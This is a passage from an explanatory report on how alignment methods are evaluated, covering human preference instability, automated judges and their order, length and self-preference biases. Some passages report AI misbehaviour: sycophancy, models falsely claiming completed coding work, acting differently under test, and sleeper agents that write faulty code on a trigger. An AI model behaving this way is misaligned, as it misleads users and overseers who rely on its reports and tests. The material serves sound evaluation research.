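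OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some releases. For GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model on a fixed set of conversations, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These figures may somewhat overstate the improvement if OpenAI produced them with the same scorer it used in training.

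The A/B test had an advantage over most published preference studies because its judges were real users asking their own questions. But OpenAI hasn't published the test's size or win rates, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update. The case is also weaker evidence about paid raters who follow written guidance than about thumbs ratings from users, who judge answers about themselves.

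### Preferences made up on the spot

A rater asked to choose will choose, whether or not they had a preference beforehand. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should check whether recorded choices are preferences at all before combining them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on questions they had never considered, and changed their answers when the wording changed. They propose four tests:

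- asking the same person the same question again later
- asking it in different words that mean the same thing
- changing the order in which the options appear
- asking several questions that should draw on the same value.

They applied the first two to existing data. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, raters' scores for two prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by no more than 15 points in 70.8%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

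The inconsistent raters also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap may come from the measure itself, because someone who rates everything 100 can't be inconsistent. The study also used only three pairs of equivalent prompts, and giving one text a score out of 100 is harder to do consistently than choosing between two texts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer, do reflect stable preferences.

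In a related experiment, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. On four trials each, Wu secretly presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One person who had chosen an explanation involving the planet Venus then praised the rival answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". This suggests that a rater's written reasons are weak evidence of why they chose an answer. Missing a swap doesn't prove that the first choice was arbitrary, though, and some people's explanations still fitted the answer they had originally chosen.

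The effect on a win rate depends on the kind of instability. Random choices move the win rate toward 50%. If 30% of judgments are coin flips and the new method wins 65% of the rest, its overall win rate is 60.5%, so it still leads, but by less. Choices that depend on the question's wording are a more serious problem, because a different wording could change which method wins. Collecting more ratings with the same wording would only make the result look more certain.

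Researchers who validate an automated judge against such ratings face the same problem. If raters chose at random in 30% of comparisons, a judge that identified every real preference would agree with them only 85% of the time. A judge could also score well by reacting to the same superficial cues as the raters. Asking the same raters to repeat some comparisons, with a few reworded, would help separate these possibilities.

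Automated judges also have unstable preferences. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its earlier reply included its reasoning, and 51.7% of the time when the reply contained only its choice.

### Whose preferences count

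Stable preferences can still differ between groups. In the survey by Petrova and colleagues, preferences differed more by age in Britain than in the United States. Magistral Medium ranked second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. A sample with too many young people would overrate the model. The survey corrected for this by weighting groups to match the census.

Suppose a new method wins 60% of comparisons among younger people and 45% among older ones. It wins 57% in a sample that is 80% young, but only about 50% in a population that is 35% young. Weighting the sample to match the population corrects the average, but a developer still has to decide whether to build one model for everyone or a different one for each group.

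Groups may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference. Researchers have to ask raters what they took the word to mean, or use a more specific word.

### Properties that raters can't see

Petrova and colleagues also asked participants which of two models was better on trust, ethics and safety. Participants called a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when they judged the models overall. After a typical conversation of six turns, most people had seen no difference between the models on safety, but the models could still differ in situations that never came up.

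Preference studies can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 10,000, a study with 600 of its answers has about a 6% chance of including even one. Even then, the win rate will hardly change. Yet ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so at one conversation each, that rate would produce 50,000 dangerous answers a week. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated how often answers that break its policies would occur in real use. It says real traffic changes over time and is hard to reproduce, but that earlier estimates could predict whether a new model would bring a very large increase in such answers.

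Raters who see only a final answer also can't tell whether the model did the work it describes, because checking that requires a record of what the model did. The GPT-5 system card reports tests in which models faced coding tasks with an obstacle they could not overcome. OpenAI's older model o3 was deceptive in 47% of cases and GPT-5's reasoning version in 17%.

A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test is harder still to evaluate, because every answer a rater sees comes from a test. Researchers have deliberately built models with a similar flaw, called sleeper agents, which write faulty programs only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Raters whose prompts lacked the trigger would see nothing wrong. Wen and colleagues found that a detector that reads a model's internal activity worked almost perfectly on a sleeper agent but hardly better than guessing on their own misleading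 models.

### How studies can measure more than preference

Giving raters more time is the simplest remedy for missed errors. In the question task, raters had three minutes, but an average passage would take about 15 minutes to read. The task was feasible, since the reference answers came from people with no time limit, but nobody has tested how much a longer limit would reduce raters' mistakes.

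Fact-checking aids can also help raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged an answer sentence by sentence, using online research, an AI fact-checking assistant or both. Judging each sentence makes raters less likely to accept a whole answer because it sounds confident. AI fact-checkers may already find errors that people overlook. OpenAI compared an automated fact-checker with human raters for GPT-5 and found 75% agreement. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the checker tended to correctly identify more errors. As with automated judges, raters should record their own judgment before they see the assistant's.

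Experts can recognise harms that users don't. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that answers falling short of the desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour itself, so the figure measures progress toward its own goals, not whether users were better off.

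Rating qualities separately draws attention to those that an overall choice can hide. When Hosking and colleagues had raters check for specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores tracked nearly all of those errors more closely. But raters don't judge each quality fully independently. When they were shown an answer to a different prompt, they also marked it down for factual errors, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

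Someone must also decide how much each scale counts. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied reviewers at a machine learning conference, who score several qualities of each paper and give it an overall rating. They estimated that nearly 16% of decisions would change if all reviewers combined those scores in the same way. A study of alignment methods should therefore report each scale separately or fix the weights before collecting the ratings.

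Outcome measures test what an answer did for people instead of asking their opinion of it. A study comparing DPO and PPO could have people read only the summary of a post and then answer factual questions about the post. A confident but wrong summary would lower their scores even if they liked it. For personal advice, researchers could ask weeks later whether people had repaired a conflict or regretted what they did. This takes longer, and because many things besides the model affect the result, it would need far more participants than a comparison of two answers.

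## How often do automated judges agree with people?

Many papers on alignment methods use an automated judge instead of collecting human ratings, which are themselves an imperfect measure of alignment. These papers cite studies in which such judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Those results depend heavily on which answers the judge compared and how the study counted ties.

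### How a judge reaches a verdict

An automated judge is a language model whose prompt contains the user's question, the answer or answers to assess, and instructions. Zheng and colleagues described three kinds of prompt.

A pairwise prompt shows the judge two answers and asks which is better. The prompt used by Zheng and colleagues tells the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the answers' order and length. The judge writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as the letter A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets, so that a program can find and record it. Because judges often favour one position, Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. An answer won only if the judge chose it both times, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

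A single-answer prompt gives the judge one answer to score from 1 to 10. The answer with the higher score wins the comparison. This saves a lot of work when there are many models. With 20 models, comparing every pair takes 190 judgments per question, while scoring each answer takes 20. But scoring produces more ties and can miss small differences between answers.

A reference-guided prompt includes a solution to the problem. It helps most with mathematics, where GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a problem it could solve. On ten maths questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt. Telling it to solve the problem before judging reduced this to 6. Having it solve the problem without seeing the two answers, then adding its solution to the prompt, reduced it to 3. These solutions added no outside knowledge,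 so they probably helped because GPT-4 had worked them out before the wrong answers could mislead it.

Programs can also extract a verdict from a model's probabilities, without reading any text it writes. Bamberger and colleagues built one such evaluator. It asks a model whether an answer meets a list of requirements, then gives a score between 0 and 1 based on how probable the model makes "yes" compared with "no".

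### Where the "over 80%" figure comes from

The claim that automated judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues. They collected answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up, from six models. These ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no alignment training. Fifty-eight raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes, and each rater judged at least 20 questions.

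| | Expected by chance | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, without ties | 50% | 85% | 81% |
| First question, with ties | 33% | 66% | 63% |
| Follow-up, without ties | 50% | 85% | 82% |
| Follow-up, with ties | 33% | 66% | 67% |

The rows without ties also leave out GPT-4's contradictory verdicts, so the 85% agreement on the first question covers only 859 of 1,343 votes. In the other 484, the person called a tie or GPT-4 had no consistent preference. The published counts imply that GPT-4 and the person agreed on only about a third of these.

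Leaving out ties also makes inconsistent judges look better than they are. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 agreed with users 83% of the time without ties, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties, the figures were 54% and 64%. GPT-3.5 gave inconsistent verdicts or called ties so often that the 83% covers only about half of the votes. A paper that reports agreement without ties should also report how many comparisons it dropped.

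Not every disagreement was a mistake by the judge. When Zheng and colleagues showed raters the GPT-4 verdicts they had disagreed with, the raters called the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of these disagreements were probably close calls, though GPT-4's confident explanations may also have swayed the raters.

### Why agreement falls when models are similar

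With ties excluded, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Chance agreement explains part of this rise. If a judge and a rater each choose the stronger model 95% of the time, they will agree on about 91% of comparisons even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. For two evenly matched models, chance agreement is 50%, so 70% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.40.

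The 85% figure is an average over all pairs of models, many of which were unevenly matched. LLaMA-13B's average win rate was at most about 15% in every question category, while GPT-4's was at least 49%. Alignment methods usually differ much less. The Stanford volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 67% to 70% of judgments, which is consistent with the MT-Bench results. Researchers comparing two similar methods should expect agreement near 70%, even if they cite the 85% figure.

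A judge that agrees with people 70% of the time can make a real lead look much smaller. Suppose people prefer a new method 58% of the time, and the judge gets 30% of comparisons wrong whichever method people prefer. The judge's win rate for the new method will be 0.58 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 0.3 ≈ 53%. Detecting a lead that small takes about 1,900 comparisons, instead of the 305 needed with human raters. This may be affordable because automated comparisons are cheap, but more comparisons won't help if the judge's errors favour one method.

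### Which tasks judges find easy or hard

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already labelled. GPT-4o agreed closely with people on some tasks. Its kappa with people was 0.84 on whether answers followed ordinary instructions and 0.72 on whether summaries were consistent with their sources. On the summaries, a single person's kappa with the combined human verdict was 0.74, so GPT-4o was about as good as a human rater. Its scores for steps in mathematical reasoning correlated with people's at 0.82.

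GPT-4o's average kappa across the tasks with fixed categories was only 0.28. It was close to zero on medical safety and negative on the safety of chatbot conversations, meaning GPT-4o agreed with people less often than expected by chance. Some models refused to judge sensitive material or gave an explanation instead of a verdict. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable replies with random labels, so refusals also lowered the measured agreement.

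Two of the study's findings matter especially for alignment research. When models gave scores, all of them agreed more with non-experts than with experts. All of them also agreed more with people about human-written text than about machine-written text, and comparisons of alignment methods usually involve only machine-written text. However, the study concentrated on labels and scores, so it is only indirect evidence about how well judges choose between two good answers.

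Karouzos and colleagues tested a newer judge, GPT-5-nano, on that kind of choice, using answers to questions from two Reddit forums, one about engineering and one about cooking. The judge agreed with people on 62% to 80% of comparisons, and people agreed with each other on 69% to 77%. Karouzos and colleagues call these ranges comparable, but they used only 60 items and three raters per forum, so each figure could easily be off by 10 points. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and its results are not clearly better than GPT-4's in 2023.

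Judging is harder still when the quality of a text is difficult to check. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Such proposals have no answer key, so Anthropic used human judgment as the standard and looked for pairs on which the researchers agreed, which should have made the task easier. The best model matched the researchers on only 60% of the 92 pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimated that an experienced researcher would match them on 77%. With so few pairs, the 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the model may have done little better than chance.

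A commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers and the models both judged the proposals too quickly. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the models used little reasoning and could not search the web. A longer evaluation might change both the researchers' preferences and the models' scores.

### The alternative annotator test

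None of these studies settles how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid choosing a fixed threshold. They check whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as a member of that group does. The test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge rate the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
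2. The researchers leave out one person. For each item, they calculate the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person left out.
3. The judge gets a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and the person gets a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. If the shares are equal, both get a point. The average number of points per item is called the advantage probability.
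4. The researchers subtract a cost allowance from the person's advantage probability, because people cost more than the judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The judge beats the person if its advantage probability is significantly higher than this reduced figure.
6. The researchers repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

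The cost allowance can change the result. Suppose a judge and an expert both rate 100 comparisons. The other experts agree more with the judge on 15, more with the expert on 20, and equally with both on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge's advantage probability is 0.80 and the expert's is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to beat 0.65, and its 0.80 is significantly higher (p ≈ 0.006). The judge therefore "beats" an expert who did slightly better. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge would have to beat 0.75, and the difference would no longer be significant.

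Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with up to six judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two judges could not process images, so they were not tested on the last two tasks in the table.

| Task | Raters | Cost allowance | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
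| Better of two conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
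| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

These results come from prompts without worked examples. With four examples in the prompt, two judges passed on SummEval, but none passed on MT-Bench with any prompt. By this test, then, the MT-Bench data behind the "over 80%" figure do not justify replacing raters. The failure is only weak evidence against the judges, because the test used 120 comparisons with about two raters each, and leaving one out usually left only one person to compare with.

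Results also varied within a task. The experts rated emotional support on ten qualities. Every judge passed the test for sensitivity, and one or two judges passed for each of five other qualities. None passed for the remaining four, which often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. On skin lesions, judges did well on colour and badly on shape. Researchers should therefore test a judge separately on each criterion the experts use.

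Changing the allowance could reverse most of these results. The judges that Calderon and colleagues examined passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3 and failed on almost every one when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose the allowance before they see the results.

### What newer judges can and can't do

Bamberger and colleagues used part of this test in their 2026 study, in which 288 people on Prolific chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The judge, GPT-5-mini, matched the majority on 72% of the pairs and had an advantage probability of 0.841. This is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would score about 0.66. The participants agreed with each other only 56% of the time, about what we would expect if every pair split them 67 to 33. A judge loses to a participant only if it sides with the minority while the participant sides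 with the majority. With that split, a coin flip would lose on 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 34% of pairs and win or tie on the other 66%.

Each participant also judged only ten pairs, which is too few to compare the judge reliably with that person. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to studies like this one. It repeatedly draws three people's verdicts on each item, replaces one with the judge's, and uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement before and after. The judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. For example, if alpha is 0.28 among people, disagreement is 0.72, so alpha may fall by about 0.07.

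Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model could handle every dataset. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). With the best of up to five prompts for each judge, they passed in 95 cases (47%), but that figure is too optimistic because the prompts were chosen on the same data. With at least one prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Gemma 3 12B, which is small enough to run on a researcher's own computer, passed on 8 of 17, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed on 2 of 12.

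The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among three people, and then after each judge replaced one of them, all with the standard prompt.

| Task | People only | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between model answers (MultiPref) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
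| Moral judgments (Scruples) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-350) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Automated judges seem to have become better at judging summaries. In the 2025 study, no judge passed on SummEval without worked examples, but Gemini 3.1 Pro now agrees with people more than people agree with each other. However, the two tests work differently, and newer models may have seen SummEval in training because it is public. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well at judging preferences between model answers, the task closest to comparing alignment methods, but GPT-5.6 Terra lowered agreement on that task.

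Safety remains difficult for automated judges. All five Gemini and GPT judges lowered agreement on the safety conversations in DICES-350, where GPT-4o had done worse than chance in JUDGE-BENCH. Every judge also lowered agreement on persuasiveness, and none passed.

Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random could pass if alpha among people was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Alpha was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, and it was 0.118 in the study of persuasive arguments.

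### What passing the test doesn't show about two methods

A judge that passes these agreement tests can still choose the wrong method. Suppose most raters prefer a new method's answer in 54 of 100 comparisons, and the judge matches the majority in 85. If its 15 errors are evenly split, it will give the new method about 54 wins. If all 15 favour the baseline, it will give the new method only 39. The judge could pass in both cases, because the tests measure how often it agrees with people but not which method its errors favour.

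The cost allowance is also large compared with the leads that papers report. With an allowance of 0.2, a judge can pass even if it does somewhat worse than the experts it replaces. That may be acceptable for labelling a large dataset, where small losses in quality matter less than cost. It is harder to justify when the judge must detect a lead of 8 points, as in the DPO study, or a lead of 4 points.

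A pass also applies only to the kind of answers in the test. A judge that passes on conversations from six very different chatbots may not pass on summaries from two models trained from the same starting point. Because the standard tests measure agreement with all raters as a group, a judge can pass by following the majority even if it consistently disagrees with a minority. Omar and colleagues recommend testing the judge separately against each group whose views matter.

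Researchers who use a judge to compare two methods should also collect human ratings of those methods' own answers, then calculate the judge's and the raters' win rates on the same pairs. Rafailov and colleagues did this for DPO and PPO, and GPT-4 favoured PPO more than the volunteers did.

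## How can a judge rank two methods wrongly?

An automated judge can reverse the ranking of two methods if it errs more often when people prefer one method than when they prefer the other. If its error rate is the same in both cases, its errors only pull the win rate towards 50%.

A judge can rank two methods wrongly if its errors favour one of them even modestly. Suppose people prefer a new method to the baseline in 54% of comparisons. If the judge disagrees with them on 30% of those comparisons and 20% of the rest, it will pick the new method only 47% of the time. This imbalance can come from the order of the answers, their length and formatting, their resemblance to the judge's own writing, and training data that the judge labelled.

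### The order of the answers

Many judges favour whichever answer comes first in the prompt, or whichever comes second. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the judges' training data or the way language models process text from left to right caused this, but they tested neither idea. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening MT-Bench question twice, then showed judges the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent in 65% of cases and favoured the first position in 30%. An early Claude model favoured the first position in 75%. That figure fell to 11% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so part of the model's bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the two answers apart.

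Current judges range from having almost no position bias to being badly biased. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from an even split, Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4, GPT-5.4 was 8.3, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19.2. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 when it judged the same pairs again. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so repeating the test in the same order can't reveal this bias.

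Order bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries and swapped the order of the answers. In 795 comparisons it chose the same position both times, and in 794 of those it chose the second position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position both times in only 106 comparisons, and in 68 of those it chose the second. A study should therefore measure order bias on its own prompts and answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, as they usually are when researchers compare two good alignment methods.

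Showing the answers in random order stops position bias from favouring one method, as it does with human raters. Judging every pair in both orders, as in the MT-Bench study, balances the positions exactly but doubles the number of judgments.

Neither remedy recovers the preferences that the bias hides. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge answers in both orders. The verdict reversed in 55.4% of pairs. Indecision alone can't produce a rate that high. If a judge ignores the order and picks a given answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

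If those reversals count as ties, only 44.6% of pairs have a winner. A method that wins 60% of the pairs with a winner has an overall win rate of about 54%. Dropping the ties brings the rate back to 60%, but it then covers only the pairs that the judge ranked consistently.

### Length and formatting

Answer length is harder to balance than answer order, because alignment training often makes answers longer. In AlpacaFarm, the SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, and PPO more than doubled their length. A judge that favours long answers will favour PPO over SFT on most prompts, whichever answer comes first.

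Zheng and colleagues tested whether automated judges favor longer answers, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They put a reworded copy of each list in front of the original, which made the answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

GPT-4 was much less robust when longer answers also added detail. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's own ordinary answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's win rate against those answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be as detailed as possible.

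Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, pasted each of GPT-4's answers three times and found that the repeated versions lost to the originals. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The judge seems to have rewarded the amount of information in an answer, which usually grows with length, rather than length alone.

Newer judges may be less sensitive to length. For all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They used one pairwise prompt on MT-Bench and switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it. They warn against assuming the result holds elsewhere. The study also didn't alter any answers, so it doesn't show that padding an answer would leave the verdict unchanged.

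Formatting can also lead a judge to rank two methods wrongly. Dubois and colleagues found in AlpacaFarm that both human raters and automated judges tended to prefer answers with lists. Since people share this preference, a judge is mistaken when its preference for lists is stronger than theirs, not simply because it has one.

### How a length-controlled win rate works

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* uses a regression to estimate how often the judge would prefer a model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For a model m, a baseline b and a prompt x, it predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

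$$\Pr(\text{judge prefers } m) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

The model term measures how strongly the judge prefers the model's answers, apart from their length. In the length term, ℓ is the length of an answer, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh levels off, a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The prompt term accounts for prompts that suit one model better than the other.

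The researchers fit the formula to the judge's verdicts, set the length term to zero, and average the predictions over all prompts. Suppose the model term is −0.2, φ is 0.8, and a model's answers are longer than the baseline's by exactly s. If we ignore the prompt term, the judge prefers the model 60% of the time. Setting the length term to zero lowers this to 45%, so the model loses to the baseline instead of beating it.

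The adjustment narrowed the range between concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also changed the ranking of models. A Mistral model trained with DPO, which picked the best of 16 answers to each prompt, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while a June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

Across 38 models, the length-adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, up from 0.94 before the adjustment. That improvement could still be chance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues also found that answers with almost no content could score higher under length control, so a decent score on an automatic benchmark doesn't guarantee that the answers contain anything useful.

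### When removing length also removes quality

An answer may be longer because it repeats itself or because it explains more. The regression adjusts only for length, so it removes part of the credit in both cases. Hu and colleagues compared people's preferences with GPT-4's verdicts on answers that GPT-4 Turbo gave under different instructions. Each figure is a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

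| Instruction | People | Judge, unadjusted | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The unadjusted judge was within about 5 points of people in every row. Length control made the judge less accurate each time and turned a clear win into a near tie in the last row. These results are consistent with length control improving the match with Chatbot Arena, because differences in length between models may largely reflect habits such as padding, while the extra length here came from asking one model for fuller answers.

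Hu and colleagues proposed comparing answers of similar length instead of adjusting the verdicts afterwards. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and compared each answer with a reference from its own band. With this method, the win rate for the detailed, relevant and logical answers was 58.9% when people judged and 57.8% when GPT-4 did. But changing a reference answer's length can also change its quality, and GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged the comparisons.

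Comparing a model's answers with references of matching length helps check how much DPO's gains depended on length. In the Tülu 2 models, DPO made answers 39% to 45% longer. With ordinary AlpacaEval references, it raised the win rate by 4.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.3 for the 70-billion-parameter one. With references of matching length, the gains were 3.2 and 7.0 points. Most of DPO's gain remained, though the two sets of references differ in difficulty, so the figures aren't on quite the same scale.

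If the ordinary and length-controlled win rates point to different winners, the researchers need to ask raters whether the extra text was useful.

### Preference for the judge's own or related text

A judge may favour its own answers because they are familiar or because they are better, and a win rate doesn't show which. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and the early Claude model gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers had too little data to conclude that self-preference caused the higher win rates.

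Later studies control for answer quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare how often a judge picks its own inferior answer with how often it picks a similarly poor answer from an equally capable model. A weak judge may pick a bad answer because it can't solve the problem, rather than because the answer is its own.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as almost equal. It measured how often each model chose its own answer with the pair shown in both orders, then subtracted how often the model chose a comparable answer from another model. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time and the comparison answers 43%, a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 23 points against its own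 answers. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers.

These figures depend on whether the pairs really were equal in quality. The two scoring models' ratings correlated at only 0.66. If both missed a real strength in LongCat's answers, LongCat's correct choices would look like self-preference. Three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult set of answers into groups of equal quality, and they agreed with the automatic classification on 80% of pairs.

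*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate selections that they and other models had made. Both of those models rated their own selections higher. After accounting for quality, the study found no significant self-preference on average. But the judges varied widely, so researchers can't tell from the average whether a particular judge favours itself.

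A judge may also favour models related to it. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, no model judged its own answers, but each of the four model families judged answers from all four. Measuring bias by how much more a judge supports its own family's answers than other families' answers mixes bias with answer quality. By this measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest in the study and Yi's the weakest.

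Awuni and colleagues tested whether the same answers did better with a judge from their own model family. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The bias was about 7.6 points for both families and averaged 6.7 points across all four. This average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top-ten list from AlpacaEval.

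Familiarity probably explains part of this bias. On average, judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave each token in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the most biased models by having the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take a majority vote. Another approach is to compare answers from the same underlying model, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) did by having GPT-5.1 judge two sets of its own answers. Alignment studies often do this because both methods start from one model. But if only one method trains on text written by the judge, that method's answers may still be more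 familiar to the judge.

### When the judge also labels the training data

Many researchers now use automated judges both to provide training preferences and to evaluate models. If they use the same judge for both, the model learns to produce what that judge prefers, even where the judge is mistaken, and the evaluation counts the result as an improvement.

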